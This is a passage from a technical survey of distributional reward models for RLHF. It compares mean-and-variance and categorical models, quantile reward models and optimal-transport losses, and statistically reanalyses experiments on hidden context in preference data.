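*Intransitive Dice* (2013) traces the paradox to a short 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła. The cycle can be somewhat stronger than 56%. Suppose everyone rates $c$ at 3, while $a$ is a 4 to 62% of judges and a 1 to the rest, and $b$ is a 2 to 62% and a 5 to the rest. With independent draws, $a$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $a$, each 62% of the time. According to *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020), the weakest majority in a cycle of independent quantities can be at most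 61.8% for three quantities, as in this example, 66.7% for four, and never more than 75% however long the cycle.

Real groups of judges can exceed the limit on majorities in a cycle of three responses. If a third of the judges rank the responses $a, b, c$, another third $b, c, a$ and the rest $c, a, b$, then two thirds prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. No categorical model can reproduce these majorities, because it draws each response's reward independently and so can't represent how a judge's opinions of the three responses depend on each other.

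It is hard to say how much cycles matter in practice. Demler and Demler found one in a trial with 25,371 participants, where each of four treatment groups tended to outlive the next and the last tended to outlive the first, but the margins were very small. Weaker departures from a consistent ranking matter more for reward models. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines three conditions that economists use to classify them. If $a$ beats $b$ at least half the time and $b$ beats $c$ at least half the time, each condition sets a minimum for how often $a$ must beat $c$.

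| Condition | Required win rate of $a$ over $c$ | Reward model that always meets it | Example that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | At least the higher of the other two rates | Bradley-Terry | The handwriting specimens with equal means and different spreads |
| Moderate transitivity | More than the lower of the other two rates, unless all three are equal | Mean-and-variance | The three options with expected utilities 6, 2.8 and 2 |
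| Weak transitivity | At least 50% | Mean-and-variance | The cycle at 5/9 |

Bradley-Terry could not fit the handwriting example because it requires strong transitivity. C tied with B, and B beat A 93% of the time, so C would have had to beat A at least 93% of the time, but it did so only 75% of the time. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) explains that moderate transitivity holds in any model where the win rate depends on the gap in utility between two options divided by a distance between them. The standard deviation of the difference between two normal draws acts as such a distance, even when the draws are correlated.

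Siththaranjan and colleagues used three options to show that Borda count can differ from expected utility, and the preferences among those options violate the moderate condition. Option $a$ beats $b$ 60% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time, so a normal model must have $a$ beat $c$ more than 60% of the time, but the true rate is exactly 60%. The model can only get close by making $a$ extremely divisive. Suppose $b$ and $c$ have equal spreads and means one unit apart, and the model matches the 60% and the 90%. With a standard deviation of 10 for $a$, it predicts that $a$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, and with 100 it predicts 60.4%. Fitting the model to unlimited votes would keep increasing $a$'s standard deviation. A categorical model can fit all three rates exactly with only five bins.

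### Two camps

Suppose half of all judges value a response at 0.1 and the other half at 0.9. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts 38% of judges between 0.3 and 0.7, where there are none, and 21% outside the range from 0 to 1.

The two distributions also predict different votes. The table shows how often the response would beat rivals that all judges value equally.

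| Value of the rival | Win rate with two camps | Win rate with the matching normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 13% |

With two camps, improving the rival from 0.2 to 0.8 changes nobody's vote, whereas with the normal distribution each improvement wins over some judges. A categorical model could therefore learn the camps from comparisons with a range of uncontroversial rivals, while a mean-and-variance model would fit a smooth curve to the same votes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which proposes a later categorical reward model, lists the ability to represent several peaks among the advantages of discrete ratings.

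A developer who sees only the variance knows how widely judges' values spread but not how the judges divide. A standard deviation of 0.4 around a mean of 0.5 could come from two equal camps, from a bell curve, or from 96% of judges agreeing exactly on 0.5 while 2% say 2.5 and 2% say −1.5. A developer might offer two camps a choice of styles, but would want to read the comments of a tiny minority with strong views. For a distribution of any shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most a quarter of judges are two or more standard deviations from the mean. For a normal distribution, the share is under 5%.

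The variance is more informative on a bounded scale. In the ten-bin model, a flat distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.32, and any distribution with the same mean and a larger standard deviation must have more than one peak. At the maximum standard deviation of 0.5, half the judges are at 0 and half at 1. But someone with a categorical model can look at the ten probabilities directly, and these contain more information than any variance calculated from them.

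### One judge reads both responses

Both forms draw the utilities of the two responses independently, even though the same person judges both in each comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators tend to judge similar responses similarly, and add a correlation between the two utilities to the normal form during training.

In an example with utilities from a synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, half the judges value $a$ at 1.8 and $b$ at 1.6, and the other half value both at 0. The first group always chooses $a$ and the second group flips a coin, so $a$ wins $0.5 + 0.25 = 75\%$ of the votes. Independent draws from the correct distributions give $a$ only $0.5 + 0.125 = 62.5\%$, because there is a 50% chance that $a$ draws 1.8 and wins, and a 25% chance that both draw 0 and tie. Normal distributions with the correct means and standard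 deviations predict 53%.

Training fits the observed votes, so it has to change the distributions. A mean-and-variance model could keep both means and shrink both standard deviations to about an eighth of their true values, which would hide nearly all the disagreement. A categorical model could get exactly 75% by moving the lower half of $a$ up one bin, but this implies that judges who get nothing from either response prefer $a$.

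More generally, if all responses have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, an independent normal model fits every vote perfectly with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the apparent spread. Some of this loss is harmless, such as when a generous judge adds one unit to every response's score. This changes no votes, and few developers would want to count generosity as disagreement.

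A shared taste can do more damage, because it can make the model attribute the disagreement to the wrong response. This could happen with two jokes and a plain answer, where a person's taste for humor affects how they rate both jokes.

| Response | Utility to the half who like jokes | Utility to the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Joke $a$ | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Joke $b$ | 1.6 | 0 |
| Plain answer $c$ | 1 | 1 |

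Every judge prefers $a$ to $b$, and each joke splits the votes 50/50 with the plain answer. Independent draws rank $a$ above $b$ every time only if every possible value of $a$ is higher than every possible value of $b$. The plain answer can then tie with both jokes only if half of its probability lies below $b$ and half above $a$. A categorical model that fits these votes perfectly must represent the plain answer as the one that splits the judges, and the jokes need no spread. A mean-and-variance model can't fit the votes exactly, but it can come arbitrarily close if the plain answer's distribution is wide enough.

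A second plain answer, worth 0.9 to everyone, would also need half of its probability below the jokes and half above them. It would then beat the first plain answer at least a quarter of the time, although every judge prefers the first. So no set of independent distributions, of any shape, can reproduce these two groups' votes on the four responses.

This seems a more serious weakness than the inability to represent a cycle, because the method is meant to show developers which responses are divisive. The derivation doesn't determine what compromise a trained model would reach across many jokes and plain answers. The error may also be hard to notice. For three responses, Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculated that independent distributions can produce 63% of all possible combinations of win rates. Judges who each have a consistent ranking can produce 67%, whether or not their opinions of different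 responses are related, because any ranking satisfies one or two of the statements "$a$ beats $b$", "$b$ beats $c$" and "$c$ beats $a$". Independence therefore excludes few of the combinations that consistent judges can produce, so a close fit to the votes on three responses is weak evidence that the draws are independent.

### Tails and limits

A normal distribution has unbounded tails, so a mean-and-variance model always leaves some chance that the response with the lower mean wins, but this chance falls very quickly as the means move apart. Some real objections persist even against much worse rivals. Suppose 95% of judges value a response at 0.9, while 5% find it offensive and value it at 0. It loses 5% of votes to a mediocre rival worth 0.5, and also 5% to a poor rival worth 0.1. A normal model can match the first figure by placing the response's mean above the mediocre rival's by 1.64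 times the standard deviation of the difference between their values. If the poor rival's mean is twice as far below the response's, and its spread is the same as the mediocre rival's, the model predicts that the response loses to it only once in 2,000 votes. A categorical model can match both figures by putting 5% of the response's probability in the bottom bin. Careless clicks create the same pattern, so a categorical model may represent them as a small group of strong objectors.

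In the categorical form, if one response always beats another, their distributions can't share a bin, so ten bins can represent at most ten responses that each always beat the next. A response entirely in the top bin can never be predicted to lose more than half the time, even to a much better response. The normal form can always give a better response a higher mean, but that isn't clearly an advantage in training, where a language model may learn to exploit a reward with no upper limit.

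The bounds also make the maximum spread depend on the mean, whereas the normal form lets the two vary independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, a response with mean $m$ can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.5 for a mean of 0.5 but only 0.22 for a mean of 0.95. Sorting responses by categorical variance will therefore tend to put those with middling means at the top, and a developer may miss a well-liked response that a few judges detest.

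### What each form can express

| Pattern in the judgements | Mean-and-variance model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal means, different spreads | Yes | Yes, within the limits of the scale |
| A majority for the response with the lower mean | No | Yes |
| Majorities in a cycle | No | Yes, up to 61.8% each for three responses |
| Two camps | Only as a wide single peak | Yes, if the bins are fine enough |
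| A small group that objects whatever the rival | No | Yes |
| One taste that affects a judge's view of both responses | No | No |
| Very high mean and very wide spread | Yes | No |
| Values beyond a fixed range | Yes | No |

The categorical form can express more kinds of disagreement, but it requires more estimates for each response. A mean-and-variance model estimates two numbers, while a ten-bin model estimates nine, since the tenth probability follows from the others. The extra weights matter little, with the last layer growing from about 8,000 weights to about 41,000 in the 2023 experiments. Limited data is the bigger constraint. Each vote carries at most one bit of information, and many responses appear in only one comparison, so most of the detail in a ten-bin distribution has to come from what the model learned about other responses.

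The normal form is also easier to optimise. Moving its mean always changes the predicted vote, and the formula is smooth everywhere. In a categorical model, moving some of $a$'s probability up one bin raises $a$'s predicted win rate only in proportion to the probability that $b$ has in those two bins. If $b$ has almost none there, the loss hardly changes, so the gradient is small. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives a similar result for its own loss, which doesn't split ties. That paper uses discrete ratings because a continuous distribution of unrestricted shape has no simple formula for the win rate and requires random sampling to estimate it. The normal distribution does have an exact formula, and it needs no bins.

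When opinion has a single peak, the exact shape of the distribution often makes little difference to the votes. Suppose judges' values for $a$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those for $b$ evenly from 0.3 to 1.3. With independent draws, $b$ wins 75.5% of the time, and normal distributions with the same means and variances give 76.9%. If judges differ mainly by degree, the normal model is off by about one percentage point in this example and has far less to estimate. The case for bins depends on how often judges divide into camps and whether there are enough comparisons to show it.

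## The first experiments, 2023 to 2024

Siththaranjan and colleagues posted their paper in December 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They tested both forms of DPL, first on an artificial problem with a known answer and then on a dataset of chatbot responses that they had altered to contain a known source of disagreement.

### A coin flip on a line

In the artificial problem, each response is a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and the hidden context is a fair coin flip. Below 0.8, the response's utility is $a$ whichever way the coin lands. From 0.8 upward, the utility is $2a$ on heads and 0 on tails. The average is still $a$, so the response with the highest expected utility is $a = 1$.

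An ordinary reward model should follow the Borda count. A response below 0.8 beats everything beneath it and wins half its comparisons with responses above 0.8, so its Borda count is $a + 0.1$, which climbs to 0.9 just before the noisy region. At 0.8 the count drops to 0.45, and it rises to only 0.55 at the far end. The response there has the highest expected utility but ties with the response at $a = 0.45$. The ordinary model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained matched this curve closely, with its peak just before 0.8.

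Both forms of DPL identified the noisy region. The mean-and-variance model assigned high variance to the responses there. The categorical model split its probability about evenly between the highest and lowest scores, which Hadfield-Menell called "kind of the right thing to do here" in his talk.

The categorical shape is right because a response above 0.8 beats every response below 0.8 on heads and loses to all of them on tails. Putting half the probability at each end reproduces those results. A normal distribution fits them less well. The response at 0.9 has a true mean and standard deviation of 0.9, and a normal distribution with those values would beat the response at 0.1 in 81% of comparisons and the one at 0.7 in 59%. The actual figure is 50% for both. The mean-and-variance model can get close to 50% only by making the distributions for responses above 0.8 very wide compared with the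 gaps between the other responses. High variance for those responses is therefore good evidence that the model detects the disagreement, but weak evidence that its estimate of the amount is correct.

The problem is also close to the best possible test for DPL. If both responses in a comparison are random points on the line, 64% of comparisons involve no noise, and another 32% compare a noisy response with one that everyone values equally, which are the comparisons that reveal spread. Only 4% compare two noisy responses, where the same coin flip affects both and DPL's assumption of independent draws fails. Chatbot data has no comparable supply of responses that everyone values equally.

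### Relabelling HH-RLHF

The second test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers produced the dataset's two parts. For helpfulness, they asked a chatbot for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counts as the rejected one in training. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

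The two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. But models trained on both parts of the data learned to reward help with ordinary requests and polite refusal of harmful ones. They could do so because the prompt usually reveals which objective applies. For the same reason, the original data could not be used to test whether DPL detects hidden context.

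Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore picked half of the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5 judge them by the opposite objective. They based its instructions on those for the crowdworkers and asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing. After this, recipe requests and requests for help with a crime were each about as likely to be judged by harmlessness as by helpfulness.

This makes the test clean but the data strange. GPT-3.5 had to pick the more harmful of two harmless recipes, and many such choices must have been nearly arbitrary. GPT-3.5 also supplied all the labels that didn't fit their prompts, while people supplied the rest. The labels in the training mixture therefore differed in both objective and judge, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

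The labels were noisy even within one objective. When GPT-3.5 judged comparisons by their original objective, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers. If two judges are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 63% agreement means each is right about three quarters of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) points to a similar amount of noise in the human labels, since ten reward models, on average, favoured the rejected response in about 25% of the training pairs.

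Evidence from real annotators suggests that mixing these objectives increases disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.5% when they judged safety alone, but 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. This drop of five to seven percentage points is modest compared with the disagreement created by randomly assigning one of two opposing objectives to each comparison.

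### Explained variance with one objective and with two

The researchers trained each form of DPL on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together. If DPL detects hidden context, $r^2$ should be lowest for the combined data.

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

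In both models, $r^2$ is lowest on the combined data. In the mean-and-variance model, the share of variance attributed to hidden context rises from 11% or 23% with one objective to 47% with two. The categorical model gives a weaker signal, because its $r^2$ falls by 0.12 between the harmlessness data and the combined data, hardly more than the 0.10 difference between the two single objectives. An $r^2$ of 0.53 corresponds to mixed objectives in the mean-and-variance model but to a single objective in the categorical model.

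The number of passes through the data may account for part of the drop. The single-objective models went through their data twice and the combined models only once, so that all the models took roughly the same number of training steps. On a second pass, a model can start to memorise individual labels, which makes the votes look more predictable and the distributions narrower. That would raise $r^2$ for the single-objective models even if hidden context had no effect.

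A more basic problem is that annotators only compared responses to the same prompt, whereas $r^2$ uses the variance of mean rewards across responses to all prompts. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would change none of the predicted votes, but it could raise $r^2$ considerably. The value of 0.89 looks inflated for this reason. If the distributions were normal and similar in width, it would imply that the response with the higher mean wins 89% of votes between two responses drawn at random. Yet the ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness labels picked the response people had chosen in only 72.6% of test comparisons. Differences between prompts, which annotators never judged, could explain much of that gap.

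If DPL works, it should produce this fall in $r^2$, and both forms do. But a developer who has only one dataset, with no single-objective version of it for comparison, would have trouble interpreting a value of 0.53.

### Safe and unsafe responses

The researchers then tested whether the learned distributions could make a reward model safer. They took 187 harmful requests from an existing collection, each with one safe and one unsafe response. One response in each pair came from ChatGPT and the other from Claude. For each reward model, they counted how often the unsafe response got the higher score. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of HH-RLHF's helpfulness test comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the response people chose. The paper reports percentages, which convert exactly into numbers of pairs.

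| Reward model | Training labels | Score used | Unsafe response preferred | Pairs out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single reward | 52.4% | 98 | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Single reward | 3.7% | 7 | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single reward | 25.1% | 47 | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 57 | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 38 | 66.4% |
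| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 60 | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 25 | 66.2% |

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in the standard models. The model trained on harmlessness alone makes only seven errors, but it judges helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on both makes 47 errors.

Replacing the standard model with DPL and scoring responses by the mean slightly increased the number of errors, by 10 for the mean-and-variance model and 13 for the categorical one. All of the improvement came from the risk-averse score. The paper illustrates this score with a request for help cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the unsafe response a higher mean than the refusal, but also a larger standard deviation, because the two objectives conflict on it. The unsafe response therefore had a lower 0.01-quantile, so the risk-averse score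 ranked the refusal first.

With 187 pairs, chance could account for some of these differences. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the usual error bars are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. For a single success rate, they recommend Wilson intervals, which are more reliable on small samples. The 95% Wilson intervals here are 19% to 32% for the standard model trained on both objectives, 15% to 27% for the risk-averse mean-and-variance model, and 9% to 19% for the risk-averse categorical model.

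Because all the models scored the same pairs, two models are better compared on the pairs where they disagreed than by whether their intervals overlap. The paper gives only total errors, 47 for the standard model and 25 for the risk-averse categorical model, but these are enough to bound the result. In the least favourable case, the two models never erred on the same pair, which leaves 72 disagreements split 47 to 25. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time, and any shared errors would make the evidence stronger. The improvement from the categorical form is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which pairs were chosen.

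The mean-and-variance form's advantage over the standard model is less certain. It made 38 errors to the standard model's 47, and in the least favourable case chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly 40% of the time. The difference would pass the conventional 5% threshold only if the two models disagreed on 17 pairs or fewer. The 13-pair gap between the two risk-averse scores is also uncertain, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time in the least favourable case. The finding that both forms did worse than the standard model when scored by their means is uncertain too.

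These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If several pairs involve similar requests, the sample is effectively smaller, and Bowyer and colleagues found that methods that ignore such clusters give intervals that are too narrow. The calculations also don't account for variation between training runs.

Ties could make the categorical model look better than it is, because the unsafe response must score strictly higher to count as an error. Two responses can easily tie if the 0.01-quantile has to be one of ten bins. On the helpfulness test, however, a tie would count against the model, and its accuracy stayed at 66.2% when the researchers switched from the mean to the quantile. Either ties were rare on ordinary prompts or the quantile calculation was fine enough to break them.

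The paper concluded that risk aversion reduces unsafe preferences without hurting helpfulness accuracy. That is fair for the categorical model compared with its own mean. But both risk-averse scores were about two percentage points less accurate than the standard model. That is a small loss for 22 fewer errors, but less obviously worthwhile for nine.

The result may depend on how the researchers built the disagreement. They applied two opposing objectives to about half the data each, which created two camps of about equal size. The categorical form suits this pattern, and a 1% quantile is certain to capture it. Annotators whose views differ by degree would be a harder test. The researchers also didn't train a language model on any of these scores. Reinforcement learning would test a reward model much harder than choosing between two finished responses does, because it would search for any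 text that the model wrongly rates as both good and uncontroversial.

### Early tests by other groups

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, returned to both problems with a different method, which keeps a population of reward functions and repeatedly filters them against the recorded votes in random order, so that the surviving functions fit different groups of annotators. On the line from 0 to 1, the researchers used an extra set of votes from each group, 2% of the size of the training set, to pick that group's function, and recovered the utilities of both the heads group and the tails group.

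A DPL model can't do this, because its distributions don't show which judges gave which values. Suppose half the judges value A and B at 1 and C at 0, while the other half value A and B at 0 and C at 1. All three options have the same distribution, half at 0 and half at 1. But A followed by B benefits only the first group, while B followed by C benefits both. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that this matters for tasks with several steps but not when a reward model scores one response at a time.

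For the 187 pairs, they reprinted the 2023 results beside their own. Their method preferred the unsafe response in 33 pairs when it averaged over the population and in 28 when it used the 10th percentile, with helpfulness accuracies of 66.1% and 65.7%. The risk-averse categorical model preferred the unsafe response in 25 pairs, which is too close to 28 to rank the two. Their method doesn't need a normal distribution or, as they put it, "correctly sized bins", and it adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model.

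*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) trained agents on DPL rewards in simulated control tasks, not with language models. In one task, an agent had to reach a location in a maze that varied by user. Both forms of DPL showed high variance, but the agents trained on their rewards still headed for a wrong goal. In another task, a robot arm had to place a box where the user wanted it, and the arm trained on DPL rewards chose between the two possible places at random. The paper's own method first infers a user's tastes from a few of that user's choices, and agents trained with it succeeded more often.

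The same study compared reward models on language data with two simulated users, one who always preferred the more helpful response and one who always preferred the more honest response. The data included only pairs on which the two users disagreed. With GPT-2, a small language model, DPL correctly predicted the users' choices 49.6% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model 49.8% and the new method 74.8%. When the two users are equally common, a model that doesn't know which of them is choosing can't be right more than half the time on such pairs, however accurate its distributions are. The new method could do better because it received two to eight earlier choices from the same user, which DPL was designed to work without.

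## Learning the shape of the distribution instead of assuming it, 2024 to 2026

The mean-and-variance model assumes the shape of each response's distribution, and the categorical model assumes the values it can take. Since 2024, researchers have tried to learn both from data, first with quantiles and later with a network that turns random noise into reward samples. Another group kept fixed categories but changed how training measures error. These methods mostly learn from ratings, not comparisons. A comparison shows only which of two utilities is higher, whereas a predicted distribution can be checked directly against a numerical rating.

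### Quantile regression

Quantile regression learns the values below which fixed percentages of the ratings fall, such as 10%, 20% and 30%, whereas a categorical model learns the probabilities of fixed values.

It needs a loss whose minimum is the right quantile. Let $z$ be an observed rating and $q$ the model's estimate of the $\tau$-quantile. The loss is

$$\ell_\tau(z, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(z - q) & z \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - z) & z < q. \end{cases}$$

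*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by the econometricians Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett. With $\tau = 0.5$, it penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so the best estimate is the median.

Suppose five judges rate a response 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, and the model has to estimate the 0.7-quantile. The loss is 0.7 for each point by which a rating exceeds the estimate and 0.3 for each point by which it falls short. The total loss is 7.1 for an estimate of 4, 5.6 for 7 and 6.6 for 9. Raising the estimate from 4 to 7 reduces the total because each added point saves 0.7 on two ratings and adds 0.3 on three. Above 7, each added point saves 0.7 on one rating and adds 0.3 on four, so the best estimate is 7.

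A model with one output for each quantile can describe almost any shape. If half the judges value a response at 0.1 and half at 0.9, every quantile below 50% is 0.1 and every quantile above it is 0.9, and nobody has to choose those two values in advance. But because the outputs are separate, they can be in the wrong order, for example with the 40% quantile below the 30% quantile. Fakoor and colleagues prove that sorting the outputs never increases the total loss and reduces it whenever the order was wrong.

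Quantile regression came to reward modelling from reinforcement learning, where Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, used it to predict the distribution of an agent's future reward. An earlier algorithm, C51, learned probabilities for a fixed set of values, but Dabney and colleagues gave every value the same probability and learned the values instead. Their algorithm didn't need the range of possible rewards beforehand, and its median score on a set of Atari games was 33% higher than C51's. Their agents learned from the games' numerical scores, so they didn't have to learn from comparisons.

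### Quantile Reward Models

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applied the method to language models. Its Quantile Reward Model (QRM) uses a frozen copy of FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to turn each prompt and response into a list of features. Dorka then fitted 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code style, using up to 60,000 ratings per attribute. Each quantile is a linear function of the features.

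A second network reads only the prompt and assigns the attributes weights that sum to one. A coding question might give more weight to code style, for instance. If $Q_m(\tau)$ is the $\tau$-quantile of attribute $m$ and $g_m$ is its weight, the final quantile is

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m\, Q_m(\tau).$$

Dorka trained this weighting network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the mean of the final distribution as the reward. Comparisons therefore affect the weights only through the mean. A vote that goes against the mean would widen the distribution in DPL, but here it can't widen any attribute's distribution because all the information about spread comes from the ratings.

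Those ratings may not show how much people disagree. The largest source, UltraFeedback, consists of AI feedback. If each response has one rating for an attribute, the model can estimate a spread only from how ratings vary among responses with similar features. That variation includes disagreement between raters and any real differences in quality that the frozen features miss. The spread would be wide for responses whose quality the features capture poorly, even if all raters agreed on each one.

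On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, QRM scored 91.2, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features. Most of that gain doesn't depend on predicting distributions, because ArmoRM, which uses similar attributes and weights but predicts a single number for each attribute, scored 90.8. QRM beat ArmoRM on chat, difficult chat and reasoning but scored lower on safety (91.1 against 92.2). Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting labels better, but a gap of 0.4 is weak evidence for that, and RewardBench uses only the mean of each distribution.

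Dorka also trained two language models with QRM as the reward. One maximised the mean reward. The other maximised the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the quantiles, a risk-averse score that penalises low rewards heavily. The risk-averse model finished with higher 0.05- to 0.25-quantiles and about the same mean. But QRM also supplied the quantiles for this evaluation, so the result shows that training improved QRM's scores as intended, not that people would find fewer of the responses very bad.

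QRM can't learn its quantiles from comparisons alone, because its loss subtracts each estimate from a rating. DPL's loss wouldn't work as a replacement without further changes. If each response had a list of equally likely values, the predicted vote would depend only on their order, so a small change to one value would usually leave the prediction unchanged and the gradient would be zero. Dorka leaves training on conflicting labels for the same response to future work.

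The 19 quantiles also run only from 0.05 to 0.95, so if 3% of judges find a response appalling, the quantiles may not reflect it. A normal or categorical model at least gives an estimate of the 0.01-quantile, though that estimate may be unreliable.

### A weighted sum of quantiles is not a mixture

QRM's formula takes a weighted average of the attribute distributions' quantiles, which can merge separate peaks into one. This differs from Dorka's description of the final output as a mixture of those distributions, and from the presentation of QRM as a way to represent conflicting preferences as separate peaks. For example, suppose two equally weighted attributes have normal distributions with means 0 and 10, both with standard deviation 1. If $z_\tau$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the standard normal, the attributes' quantiles are $z_\tau$ and $10 + z_\tau$. Their average is $5 + z_\tau$, which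 is the $\tau$-quantile of a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1.

| | Weighted sum of quantiles | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks | One, at 5 | Two, at 0 and 10 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 5.1 |
| 0.25-quantile | 4.3 | 0 |
| Probability between 3 and 7 | 95% | 0.1% |

The weighted sum puts almost all its probability on values where neither attribute has any. Forecasters have known about this difference for decades. Fakoor and colleagues explain that any weighted average of the quantiles of normal distributions gives another normal distribution. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare averaging quantiles with averaging probabilities for epidemic forecasts. They recommend averaging quantiles when the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same distribution, and averaging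 probabilities when the differences between forecasts are meaningful.

*DVPO* (2025), a method for training language models, averages the quantiles from several copies of a prediction layer. This makes sense because all the copies estimate the same quantity, so the differences between them can be treated as noise. Treating the gap between helpfulness and safety as noise is harder to justify because the two are different qualities.

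The right rule for a reward model depends on how people combine the attributes. The weighted sum is correct if every judge uses the same weights and a judge who is harsh about one attribute is equally harsh about all the others. A mixture is correct if each judge cares about only one attribute and the weights are the shares of judges who care about each. Siththaranjan and colleagues created the second situation by having half of their comparisons judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. If everyone rates a response to a dangerous request 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, QRM's formula with equal weights gives it 0.5 with no spread, the kind of compromise a distribution was supposed to avoid.

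QRM can still produce several peaks if the ratings of a single attribute cluster around different values. Even then, combining attributes can create groups that don't exist. Suppose 30% of ratings for one attribute are 0 and the rest are 1, while 70% of ratings for another are 0 and the rest are 1. With equal weights, the formula puts 40% of the probability at 0.5, a value nobody gave for either attribute.

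A developer could get a true mixture from the same trained model by pooling all 361 quantile values and weighting each by its attribute's weight. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that the two kinds of average have the same mean. The RewardBench score would therefore stay at 91.2, while the variances and risk-averse scores could change a lot. This also means the score can't show which average better describes human opinion.

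### Categories with distances between them

Earlier in 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling*, had taken a different approach. Their Distributional Preference Reward Model keeps a fixed list of categories but gives each one a meaning. A response can be helpful, neutral or unhelpful, and either harmless or harmful, which makes six categories. Li and colleagues set a reward for each by hand:

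| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Unhelpful | −1 | −3 |

The model learns what share of people would put a response in each category. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for such a task, treats all wrong categories alike. Suppose 90% of people call a response helpful and harmless and 10% call it neutral and harmless. One model wrongly predicts that the 10% find it unhelpful but harmless, and another predicts that they find it unhelpful and harmful. Cross-entropy gives both models the same loss, although the second error is worse.

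Li and colleagues use optimal transport instead. This loss measures the least movement of probability needed to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one, with each amount moved multiplied by the difference in reward. The first model's loss is 0.15 because 10% of its probability has to move by 1.5, and the second's is 0.35 because the same amount has to move by 3.5. However, the loss depends on how well the rewards were set by hand. Both "unhelpful but harmless" and "helpful but harmful" have a reward of −1, so the loss doesn't penalize a model for confusing a useless refusal with working instructions for a crime.

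No large dataset of such judgements existed, so Li and colleagues had a commercial language model estimate how opinion would divide on 24,000 responses, then revise its estimates while playing characters such as a strict scientist and an impulsive teenager. The reward model therefore learned simulated disagreement. They reduced each distribution it predicted to its mean and used the mean to train a language model.

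People compared five models' responses to prompts from another dataset and chose the best one. They chose the model trained with the transport loss 29.7% of the time, the version trained with cross-entropy 17.8%, and the one trained with a Bradley-Terry reward 17.0%, so predicting categories gave little advantage without the new loss. But they chose a version with a closely related transport loss only 21.9% of the time, which suggests that the margin may depend on details of training.

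More categories would describe the distribution in more detail but are harder to predict. In *MOSLIM*, Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025) trained reward models to classify how strongly a response shows qualities such as helpfulness. Their largest model was right 96% of the time with the coarsest set of categories and 38% with the finest. Some decline is unavoidable, because even choosing a neighbouring category counts as an error.

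### Diffusion Reward Models

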